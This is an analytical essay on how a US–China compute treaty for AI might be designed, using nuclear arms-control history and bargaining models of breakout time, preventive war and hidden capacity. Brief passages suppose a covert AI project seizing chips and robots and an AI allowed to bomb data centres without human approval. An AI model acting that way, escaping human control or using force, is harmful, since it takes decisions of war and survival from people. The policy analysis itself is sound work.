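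The superpowers had to stop nuclear proliferation together. Macdonald, a reviewer in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), explains that collusion let them share the burden and kept either from exploiting the other. A superpower that disciplined its own allies while its rival did nothing would have weakened its own side. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes the method as a mix of threats and bribes.

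Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded because allies that got the bomb, above all France and China, had become less obedient. Their evidence is the negotiating record and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. Nuti, a historian writing in Maddux's forum, is not convinced by this explanation and argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany. In Nuti's view, both superpowers changed course because the Soviet Union was reaching strategic parity, which made each vulnerable to the other and gave both a reason to stabilise Europe.

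If Nuti is right, the superpowers were mostly trying to calm their own rivalry, partly by keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small. That would make the NPT a weaker example of states joining to preserve a lead. The burden would still have fallen on the states without nuclear weapons. Leading states can write terms that keep everyone else behind even when they join for stability.

A compute regime founded by the United States and China could easily take the same shape. Astral Codex Ten imagines other countries joining Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits. It expects little trouble from the places that make chips, which it describes as client states on very short leashes. Friedman thinks this is wishful thinking. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain over exemptions,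 security guarantees and access to technology.

Friedman's argument seems more convincing because the followers are in a stronger position than they were in 1968. Nvidia needs Taiwan's help to build its best chips, whereas the superpowers could build warheads without West Germany's. The two founders also might not collude at all. Macdonald wondered in 2017 whether a rising China would want to enforce non-proliferation alongside Washington as the Soviet Union had. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that great-power competition is eroding the nuclear regime that such cooperation once supported.

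### The equal treaty that some officials hoped to outgrow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missiles that shoot down other missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union the same number of sites, so on paper neither gained an edge. Maurer reconstructs how Washington arrived at the treaty and finds that the officials involved wanted quite different things.

Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than anything the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought any missile defence would upset the balance of deterrence and wanted to ban it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser,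 wanted some missile defence and some limits on it. A May 1969 memo expressed hope for an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

That August the first phase of Safeguard passed the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their twelve sites any time soon, while the Soviets could keep building without such opposition. So they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit Moscow to what Congress was willing to fund for the United States. This put them on the same side as Rogers and Smith, for nearly the opposite reason. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately.

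Laird and Packard soon regretted it. Once it seemed the Senate might fund more sites, the Defense Department began asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. The negotiators later reduced the demand to two to one. The department then suggested that the United States have thousands of short-range interceptors around its missile silos while the Soviets kept their single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality. The treaty gave each side two sites, which the two governments later cut to one each.

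The advocates of advantage did get some less obvious concessions. The United States could keep an operating site and continue testing. It could also research more exotic technologies, but not test them. Either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary.

A ban on both sites and testing would have made it very hard for the Soviets to work in secret, whereas permitting limited testing required complicated definitions covering radar power and how each side could test its anti-aircraft missiles. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own options open. So a leader wants to see what the follower is doing, but it may reject the rule that is easiest to check if that rule would also stop its own research.

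The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty after George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. Russia had refused to amend the treaty, missile defence had improved, and Washington was worried about smaller missile arsenals such as North Korea's. Maurer argues that the withdrawal, which many people saw as a betrayal, was the natural culmination for those who saw arms control as a way to gain an advantage, since the treaty had held back the other side's defences until the United States was ready to build its own.

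That seems right about what Laird and Packard hoped for in 1972, but crediting them with a thirty-year plan would go too far. By the 1980s supporters of disarmament had also come to support the treaty, and several presidents kept it for reasons of their own. The documents are mostly American, and Maurer describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed, so nobody can say with much confidence what Soviet leaders thought they were freezing.

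A compute treaty could easily copy this design by limiting the number of chips without restricting chip design or training methods, and by including a right to withdraw. Both sides would obey the same rule, but the side with better laboratories would be in a stronger position when it ended.

### Ratio, ceiling or cap

Who gains from a limit depends on its form and on what would have happened without it. Suppose the leader has five times the follower's compute and doubles its stock every year. If the follower's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap shrinks by a fifth each year, and the two are level after t years, where

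5 × (2/2.5)^t = 1

which gives t = ln 5 / ln 1.25, or about 7.2 years. If the follower's stock grows only 1.5-fold a year, the gap widens by a third each year. After three years it is 5 × (2/1.5)³, or about 12 to 1. Growth this fast is realistic for AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A fixed ratio lets both states grow but keeps them at five to one. This hurts the faster-growing follower, which would otherwise have caught up in about seven years, and helps the slower-growing one, which would otherwise have fallen much further behind. A halt to all new chips also keeps the ratio at five to one.

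An **equal ceiling** allows each state the same total. If the ceiling is a fifth more than the leader has now, which is six times the follower's present stock, the leader reaches it in about three months and has to stop. The fast follower reaches it in about two years and the slow one in about four and a half, so the ceiling lets both close the gap. It could still appeal to a leader that expected a fast follower to overtake it, because the follower has to stop at the ceiling too.

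A **capability cap** limits what AI systems can do but not the number of chips. The follower can build a system as good as the leader's best, but the leader can run many more copies of it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees whose number depends on an economy's compute, so a country with ten times the compute can put roughly ten times as many to work.

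The table shows the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's after three years, assuming a capability cap does not affect how fast either side buys chips.

| Rule | Fast follower (2.5-fold a year) | Slow follower (1.5-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| Fixed ratio | 5 | 5 |
| Equal ceiling | 1 | 1.8 |
| Capability cap only | 2.6 | 11.9 |

An agreement to fix the ratio of two states' compute benefits the leader if the follower is catching up, and the follower if it is falling behind. If the two governments agree about which is happening and care only about their relative position, one of them should refuse.

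The two sides may still agree on a ratio if not racing would spare both so much expense or danger that even the side the ratio disadvantages gains overall. The leader can also offer something else in exchange, as the United States did with its Pacific bases. Or each side may be pessimistic about its own prospects, which was roughly Laird's position in late 1969. But if both are confident about their prospects, neither will want a ratio.

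### Which kind of follower is China?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest estimate, which is that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. In 2025 RAND put the shares at 77% and 12%, or a little over 6 to 1, but the two estimates may count different things, so they don't establish a trend. China's share is also uncertain, partly because of smuggling.

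For now China looks like the slow follower. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a ratio of 26 to 1. The ratio of existing stock is 7 to 1, so adding chips at 26 to 1 would widen the American lead. The production figures somewhat overstate the difference, since Nvidia also sells outside the United States and Chinese companies have other sources of chips. But the lead would grow even if the true ratio of new chips were much lower, as long as it stayed above 7 to 1.

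Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to recover quickly either. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The spending gap is also large. Chan testified to a US House committee in 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

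If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year and Chinese compute only doubled, a 7 to 1 American lead would become about 14 to 1 in three years. If the United States expected this, it would have no obvious reason to freeze the ratio today, since doing so would benefit China.

The longer term is harder to predict. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, and the newer estimates support them. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share, measured by the power its chips use, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. A contributor to the LessWrong page *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* goes much further, giving China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, the contributor argues, China might have mastered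 the most advanced chipmaking machines and American developers might be running short of electricity.

Beijing's strategy seems to depend on a slow start. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes it as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag in compute for about ten years while working to catch up in chip production. A permanent ratio would stop a government that believes in this plan just as it expected to catch up.

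China's growth in computing power also depends on decisions made in Washington. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In a May 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in their export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models' abilities. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it is not neutral, but the idea also has support in government. Fudan University reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same month that the United States must preserve its areas of dominance, and that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge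 technology to a country that could reverse-engineer it and leap ahead.

Export controls give the leader another way to freeze its lead, without China's agreement or Chinese inspectors in American data centers. But some chips still reach China, and the controls reveal little about what China does with the chips it has. A monitoring regime could do better on both counts, though it would have to do much better to persuade a government that thinks the controls are working.

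### Would a tie suit anyone?

Plan A would cap capabilities at a shared level, and the systems built under that cap would be open to users everywhere. Astral Codex Ten expects China to welcome this arrangement as an enforced tie.

But a cap alone would not produce a tie, and the plan's supporters seem to know this. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started level, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, and "could easily crush its rival". The proposed solution is to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. A tie would therefore require the two countries to regulate each other's economic growth as well as their AI, which is a lot to ask of a compute agreement.

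Someone also has to decide what lies above the cap. In an episode from *AI 2040*, which a critic quotes in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. After the two presidents bargain, trade threats and yell at each other, Xi agrees to a ban as long as the United States accepts the same one, even though the discovery being shelved is Chinese.

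The critic objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes, and suspects that no procedure would be acceptable to both countries. The AI Futures Project replies that handling disputes imperfectly, case by case, would still be a significant improvement on the status quo. That may be true for the world as a whole, but a state that expected to lose most of the disputes might disagree.

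Friedman's more basic objection is that China may not value a tie on these terms. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, economic development and military modernisation. Its leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a less capable AI industry that they control to a more capable international consortium that exposes their research and constrains their armed forces.

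If so, Astral Codex Ten considers how a tie would help China's position in the race but leaves out its effect on China's independence. Friedman's evidence is mostly official policy, which supports international AI safety alongside sovereignty and "development rights". This shows what Beijing cares about, but not how much independence it would trade for parity, since nobody has offered it parity.

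The American difficulty is simpler. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman points out that these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Two commenters in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* largely agree. One thinks China might accept equality but never a deal that enshrines American superiority, and the other adds that America will insist on staying ahead. The post grants that, if they are right, there are probably no terms both sides would prefer to no deal, at least unless Washington gets much else in return. But it also notes that many agreements looked impossible before they were signed.

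The older treaties partly support each side of this argument. Japan accepted an inferior position when it got something in return, but later found that position intolerable. The Soviets held out for equality in 1972 and got it, even though important people in Washington believed the United States was ahead.

But the Americans who supported the ABM Treaty were giving up a lead that Congress would not let them use. American companies are using their lead in compute and building data centres as fast as they can. The ABM precedent would become more relevant if Congress or the voters began to block data centres, because the United States would then have much less to lose from a rule that also stopped China from building them.

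A rule could also change over time. Suppose a treaty fixed the ratio at 7 to 1 for three years and then narrowed it each year until the two countries were level. An American government that thought the next few years would decide everything might accept, since it would stay ahead during those years. A Chinese government with a ten-year plan might accept as well. The deal would fail if the Chinese government also came to believe that the next few years would decide everything.

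## Joining to buy time

A state may join an agreement mainly to gain time. Such a state expects the agreement to lapse, or plans to leave it, and thinks it will be in a stronger position by then. It may comply fully in the meantime.

A state that joins to buy time could use that time to catch up by permitted means, such as building power stations and chip factories while a cap holds the leader back. It could prepare to leave, keeping chips, staff and plans ready so that it can move before its rival when the limits end. Or it could make AI safer and better prepare its own institutions for AI before anyone builds something more dangerous. Catching up and preparing to leave both threaten the other side, but safety work need not, and the other side may want it just as much.

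Plan A's case for buying time is about safety. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He says even a decade would probably not be enough with only human researchers, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed.

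But agreements do not last forever. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties held for a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal "barely made it two years". It concludes that the United States and China should get what they want from a pause within a decade or two. If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. So even a government that joins purely for safety has to consider what its rival could do once the deal ends.

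### When power shifts during the deal

Suppose a treaty lets a follower grow from a fifth of the leader's compute to parity over ten years. The follower at first accepts terms that reflect its weaker position, but by year ten it can demand better ones, whatever it promised earlier. A leader that foresees this may prefer to race, or even attack, while it is still ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Inspectors cannot solve it, because measuring the follower's current capabilities doesn't reveal what it will want once it is stronger.

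Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, work the problem out for nuclear weapons. Their model resembles Coe and Vaynman's, with state A bargaining with a weaker state B that may be arming in secret, but the only costly action open to A is war. Once B has the bomb, A gives it a larger share and they do not fight. Without a deal, Bas and Coe prove, B always invests when it has the chance. Once A knows that B is close to success, A attacks at once if

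[δλ/(1 − δ)] × (p − pₙ − c_A − c_B) > 1 − p + c_A

where δ and λ mean the same as in Coe and Vaynman's model (the weight of the next period, and the chance that one period of work succeeds) and

- p is the share A could expect from a war now, and pₙ the share it could expect once B has the bomb;
- c_A and c_B are what a war would cost each side per period.

The left side is what A expects to lose later by waiting, after allowing for the cost of war. The right side is the most B could give A now not to fight, which is everything in dispute minus what A would get by fighting. B would also promise to demand less later, but A has no reason to believe that promise.

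With δ = 0.95, p = 0.9, pₙ = 0.6 and war costs of 0.05 for each side, the right side is 0.15. If B has a 20% chance of success in each period, the left side is 0.76 and A attacks. If the chance is 2%, the left side is 0.076 and A tolerates the programme. The threshold is about 4%, at which B would take 25 periods on average to succeed.

Usually A does not know how far B has progressed. Suppose B has a 20% chance each year of completing an early stage, which A can tolerate, and then a 10% chance each year of completing a late stage, which A cannot. A would notice a finished bomb but has no other information about B's progress. By Bas and Coe's formula, A should put the chance that B has reached the late stage at 18% after one year without a bomb, 59% after five and 80% after ten. A reliable report that B is still in the early stage returns the estimate to zero.

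A watches and waits until the bomb seems imminent, then attacks, sometimes by mistake. While it waits, A too is buying time, because it would rather not fight a war that may turn out to be unnecessary. Bas and Coe also find that delaying a nuclear programme, or monitoring it better, can encourage proliferation. A state that thinks it has plenty of time, or expects good warning, is more willing to wait, which gives the programme more chances to succeed.

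The 2016 model leaves out deals. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that the model treats B's promise not to build as worthless because B could always build in secret. Bas and Coe added deals in 2018. They found that the two sides can make a deal only if they would otherwise face a damaging conflict, and are most likely to make one when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building. Bas and Coe find support for this in the history of nuclear negotiations. A follower in AI could likewise turn down a compute treaty now in the hope of better terms once its chip factories have improved.

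Spaniel (2019) describes another reason to refuse. If the stronger state cannot credibly threaten war today but will be able to later, the weaker state has a limited time to arm, and it will get no concessions afterwards if it fails to do so. Spaniel applies this to the Soviet Union, which built its bomb by 1949, while the United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to start another war.

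Some scholars doubt that shifting power is enough to cause a war. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, reports Debs and Monteiro's argument that the real cause is uncertainty about whether a state is arming. A state would not start a weapons programme if it knew that doing so would provoke an attack. Attacks happen when the stronger state cannot tell whether the other is arming, as in 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme.

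If Debs and Monteiro are right, monitoring does more good than the commitment problem suggests, because it removes the uncertainty. But a compute treaty could shift power openly, because the follower's new data centres would be legal, declared and inspected, and the leader would have agreed to them. A leader worried about this needs terms that limit growth or provide some way to reverse it.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

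Three nuclear agreements show states using the time in different ways. The loosest was the moratorium on nuclear tests, which rested on parallel pledges, with no treaty or inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union had both rushed through long series of tests that autumn before stopping.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume, tested on 1 September, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

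Both sides gained from the pause. The United States had carried out roughly twice as many tests as the Soviet Union, so stopping preserved its lead for nearly three years. Its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos also used the time to study whether warheads could go off by accident, running a few dozen experiments that Washington considered too small to count as tests. The Soviet Union held back a rival that was ahead, and because it chose when to resume, it got a head start of about seven months in atmospheric testing.

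Kennedy blamed secret Soviet preparations for the collapse of the nuclear test moratorium, and said in 1962 that he would not offer another without inspections. Khrushchev may well have meant to stay when he joined in 1958, since he seems to have told his weapons scientists of the decision to resume testing only in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. But even a state that joins a pause in good faith can later benefit from being the first to leave. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if one country's laboratories kept their next training run ready to start.

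### North Korea's frozen reactor

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a more elaborate bargain. North Korea pledged to freeze and eventually end its nuclear weapons programme in return for what Martin, in *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool*, calls "a wide array of political and economic benefits". These included two modern power reactors, which the United States aimed to have ready by 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was working. The deal also let North Korea delay accounting for plutonium that inspectors had since 1992 suspected it of hiding.

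The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, according to the American think tank CNAS (2019). North Korea avoided an American attack, received the oil, and kept some 8,000 spent fuel rods on its own territory. It also worked on enriching uranium, which was a second route to the bomb, and the inspectors at its reactor could not see that work.

The United States was buying time as well. Some American officials reportedly expected the North Korean government to collapse before anyone had to deliver a reactor, and concrete pouring for the first one began only in August 2002. Two months later, the United States confronted North Korea over the uranium work. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

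The framework's freeze kept North Korea from making plutonium for most of a decade and from finishing two much larger reactors. It is therefore too harsh to dismiss the framework as appeasement that was bound to fail, as Lawrence notes American analysts have often done. A fairer criticism is that each government used the deal to wait for the other to weaken, so neither hurried to deliver what would have made it last. Domestic politics made this worse. *The End of Inhibition?* (Bell et al., 2023) argues that consensus at home has given American non-proliferation deals their long-term credibility, but the framework never had that consensus. Within weeks of its signing, voters elected a new Republican majority in Congress that disliked it.

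The fuel rods are the part of the North Korean case most relevant to a compute treaty. The freeze left North Korea's stock of material intact, so the country could start from there when the deal collapsed.

### Iran's one-year margin

The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal, agreed in July 2015, worried about this. They designed the deal around breakout time, which is how long a state would need to do what the rules forbid once it decided to break them or leave. For Iran, this meant the time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the Obama administration estimated that time at two to three months, and it wanted at least a year.

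Iran shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, it got relief from sanctions and access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets. It also kept the right to do some research on better centrifuges.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the number of centrifuges for ten years and the size and purity of the uranium stockpile for fifteen. Obama acknowledged that year that by the thirteenth year or so, with more advanced centrifuges in place, the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. His administration argued that a later president would then have the same options as before, plus years of inspectors' knowledge. So the United States and its partners were openly buying time, and critics of the deal thought Iran was too.

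The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, before anyone could find out whether Iran had joined to buy time. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019, and by 2022 American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. By June 2025 Iran held uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade, and that month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, much as Bas and Coe's model would predict for a programme close to success.

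Critics had feared that Iran would wait for the limits to expire and then try to build a bomb. That may have been the plan, but it is impossible to tell from this case because the United States withdrew first. The case does show that the commitment problem can hurt a state that disarms. Once Iran had shipped out its uranium, it had less to bargain with, and a new American president decided he could demand more.

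### Breakout time for compute

The same measure works for AI, and the arithmetic is simpler than for uranium:

breakout time = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations (FLOP) in the forbidden training run, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip, and u is its utilisation, the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Take a forbidden run of 10²⁸ FLOP, chips that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 40%. A million H100e then perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. Ten million need 29 days, and a hundred million need less than three.

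The formula leaves out the time a state needs to connect its chips, prepare the data and get the run to work. A government that left a treaty in a hurry would probably waste some of its first weeks. Careful preparation could remove most of these delays, and much of that preparation would look like ordinary business.

A state could also have done part of the work legally. Iran's breakout time depended on how much partly enriched uranium it already had, because most of the effort goes into the early stages of enrichment. Similarly, if a state has trained a model with 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, just inside the limit, and can resume where it stopped, it needs only another 10²⁷ FLOP. The million chips would then finish in 29 days instead of 289.

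Breakout time is how long other governments have to notice and respond when a state breaks out. If a treaty lets states accumulate chips, that time gets shorter every year. A state can therefore shorten its own breakout time without breaking a rule or even meaning to.

### Dry tinder

Plan A deliberately lets the world's stock of compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while holding back progress in AI software from about 2030. Tom Davidson, who set out this objection for Forethought, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder.

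The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make this process about five times faster. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than one in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The banned methods that Plan A allows companies to publish would speed up the explosion further.

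How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. As Davidson points out, someone who thinks an explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if it comes faster. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avert.

A commenter on Forethought's post thinks the largest figures cannot be right, because some steps in research take time however many chips one has. An experiment that needs a week to give a result will still need a week with more compute. This is a good reason to distrust the factor of 600, but it offers less reassurance about the factor of 25. Even if such delays used up most of the gain and a year of research still took two months, governments would have very little time to agree on a response.

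Davidson also worries that if the deal broke down after China had nearly caught up, China's industrial advantage could make it dominant. This is the commitment problem again, because even if China joined sincerely, the United States would still face a rival in 2040 that the treaty had helped to strengthen.

### Making the new chips destroyable

The AI Futures Project's plan tries to solve this problem by making the growth reversible, so that a collapse would return the two countries to roughly where they started. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The countries would also build their new data centres abroad, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, or in other countries willing to host them. If the deal broke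 down, each country could seize the other's new data centres without firing missiles at the suburbs of a capital city, or the operators would destroy the chips to prevent the seizure.

Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Davidson raises three doubts. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the explosion could be over. Destroying the chips might also take days, especially if the defector had secretly disabled the codes and sent troops to defend its data centres. And the other side might decide not to destroy them.

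The last and most serious doubt is that fear of retaliation could deter a state from carrying out the strike that Plan A threatens as punishment for defection. Under the nuclear doctrine, the same fear keeps the peace because it stops states from striking. If the United States defected and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since otherwise the United States could soon rebuild, and by then these might be most of the physical economy.

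The threat would become less credible as AI's share of the economy grew, which Plan A expects to happen. Suppose a government believes there is a probability q that its rival's project will end in disaster, in which case the government would lose L. Destroying the chips would certainly prevent the disaster, but the government would lose C by doing so. It should act only if q is greater than C/L. If C is a tenth of L, q has to be above 10%. If AI comes to run so much of the economy that C is half of L, q has to be above 50%.

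Kokotajlo accepts that destroying chips would be hugely expensive and says that it should be, because otherwise governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants them to do it only to stop something they fear even more, and to settle everything else by ordinary diplomacy. He also grants that the threat could fail. A new American president might decide that safety research had gone well enough to let companies build superintelligence. Other countries might be unconvinced but "too chicken to blow up the data centres", and could only hope that the Americans were right. Kokotajlo argues that this would still be better than no deal, because the world would have had several slower years to study the problem.

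That is a fair answer to someone who expects a disastrous race anyway, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks the race might fizzle out for lack of compute. It also gives a fairly clear strategy to a state that wants to use the deal to prepare its exit. That state can look just safe enough at each step that no other state is willing to wreck its own economy to stop it.

Another difficulty is that a strike would shift the balance of power toward the United States. Plan A projects that the United States will have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Each would keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States would therefore hold 80% of the stored chips and China 8%, so mutual destruction would reduce China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

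Restoring the old balance if the regime collapses protects the United States against a China that joined in order to catch up, although China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and chipmaking. But it also gives China the most to lose from punishing a violation. It is hard to see how to avoid this, because the more completely a collapse restores the old balance, the less willing the country that was behind will be to punish a violation by ending the regime.

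Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy, and some violations would be matters of judgment. Friedman objects more generally that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make anyone safer, and that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own views. Kokotajlo thinks some country would welcome the money and leverage from hosting, which seems plausible, but everyone would also have to trust the host government not to seize the data centres.

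### Pausing chips instead of software

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, neither side would have a large stock of new chips to turn to forbidden uses, and building one would take time.

Better software also shortens breakout time, because it reduces the operations needed for a given result. The table shows how quickly more compute and better software would each shorten breakout time from 289 days. It uses Plan A's assumption that compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, and an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year.

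| Years into the deal | Only chips grow | Only software improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 289 days |
| 1 | 58 days | 96 days |
| 2 | 12 days | 32 days |
| 3 | 2 days | 11 days |

Software progress at its usual pace would therefore use up most of the margin within three years, even with no new chips. Davidson wants regulators to slow software progress too, which would help, but they would have to restrict research as well as data center construction.

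Kokotajlo calls the alternative reasonable and says he would be very happy with it. He still prefers growth in chips, mainly because governments can destroy a chip but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI system are more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra compute would also make it possible to use safety methods that are too wasteful today. If a safe design needs ten times the compute of a dangerous one, a world with plenty of chips can run the safe one after a year or two.

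Davidson agrees that growth through chips is probably safer as long as the deal holds. He argues for starting with software because it keeps more options open. If that proves dangerous, governments can allow more data centres later, though these will take time to build. If they start with chips and then find that they can't verify the deal or aren't willing to enforce it, they will have to demolish the most valuable industry in the world. North Korea kept its fuel rods through eight years of a working freeze, and governments with trillions of dollars in data centres would have much stronger reasons to keep them.

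## Joining to conceal covert capacity

While inspectors watched North Korea's frozen reactor, the country worked on uranium elsewhere. A government could join a compute monitoring regime already planning something like this. It would declare most of its chips truthfully, let inspectors count them, and keep the rest for work the regime forbids.

A state with hidden compute wants to join because membership protects that compute from discovery. Other governments are less suspicious of a country that has opened its data centres, and inspectors spend most of their time at the sites it has declared. Membership also makes the hidden compute more valuable, because the state's rival, which may have started with far more compute, has to obey the limits. A sincere member would prefer a deal that both sides keep to no deal, but the concealing state might see no point in a deal if it had to comply.

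### When hiding pays

Let H be what the hidden capacity is worth to the state if nobody finds it, P what the state loses if somebody does, and q the chance of discovery. Hiding then beats honest membership if

(1 − q)H > qP

or, put another way, if q is less than H/(H + P). With H at 10 and P at 30, hiding pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%.

H depends on how much other states hold back. If stricter limits on the rival double H to 20, the state can tolerate a chance of discovery of up to 40%. So a state facing a 30% chance would comply with the looser limits and cheat on the stricter ones. Coe and Vaynman noticed the same problem with nuclear weapons, where a few hidden warheads matter most when the rival has none.

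In the discussion under the announcement of Plan A, one reader wanted governments to dismantle the chip industry altogether. The AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, which leaves a vast legal industry running, but might gain much more under a shutdown. While diplomats argued for years about how to restart AI safely, the covert project could keep improving its software until it was close to automating AI research.

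The reader thought the shutdown would still be safer. In a world without advanced chips and robots, a secret AI would have to build its factories and drone armies from nothing, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, it could try to seize a few per cent of the enormous legal stock of chips and use existing robots. A strict limit makes it easier for a hidden project to get ahead than a loose one does, but harder for it to use that lead.

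The hidden capacity also has to be useful while it stays hidden. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, but a government could use covert compute for years on intelligence analysis or weapons research without telling anyone. If the government aims to dominate a rival, however, it must at some point act on what it has built, and by then it needs to be strong enough to survive the response.

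### Where the inspectors go

Suppose two states each own a million H100e. One declares them all and the other declares 950,000. If inspectors visit only declared sites, and both states obey the rules there, both will pass every inspection.

A regime that inspects only declared sites places little burden on a state that hides some of its compute. That state would have kept its prohibited work off the declared clusters anyway, and each clean inspection makes its declaration look more credible. An honest state bears a slightly heavier burden because it opens all its compute to foreign inspectors. Such a regime can therefore attract the states that other members should worry about.

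Such monitoring is still worthwhile because it keeps the largest clusters out of a forbidden project, so a state that cheats can use only the computing capacity it can keep undeclared.

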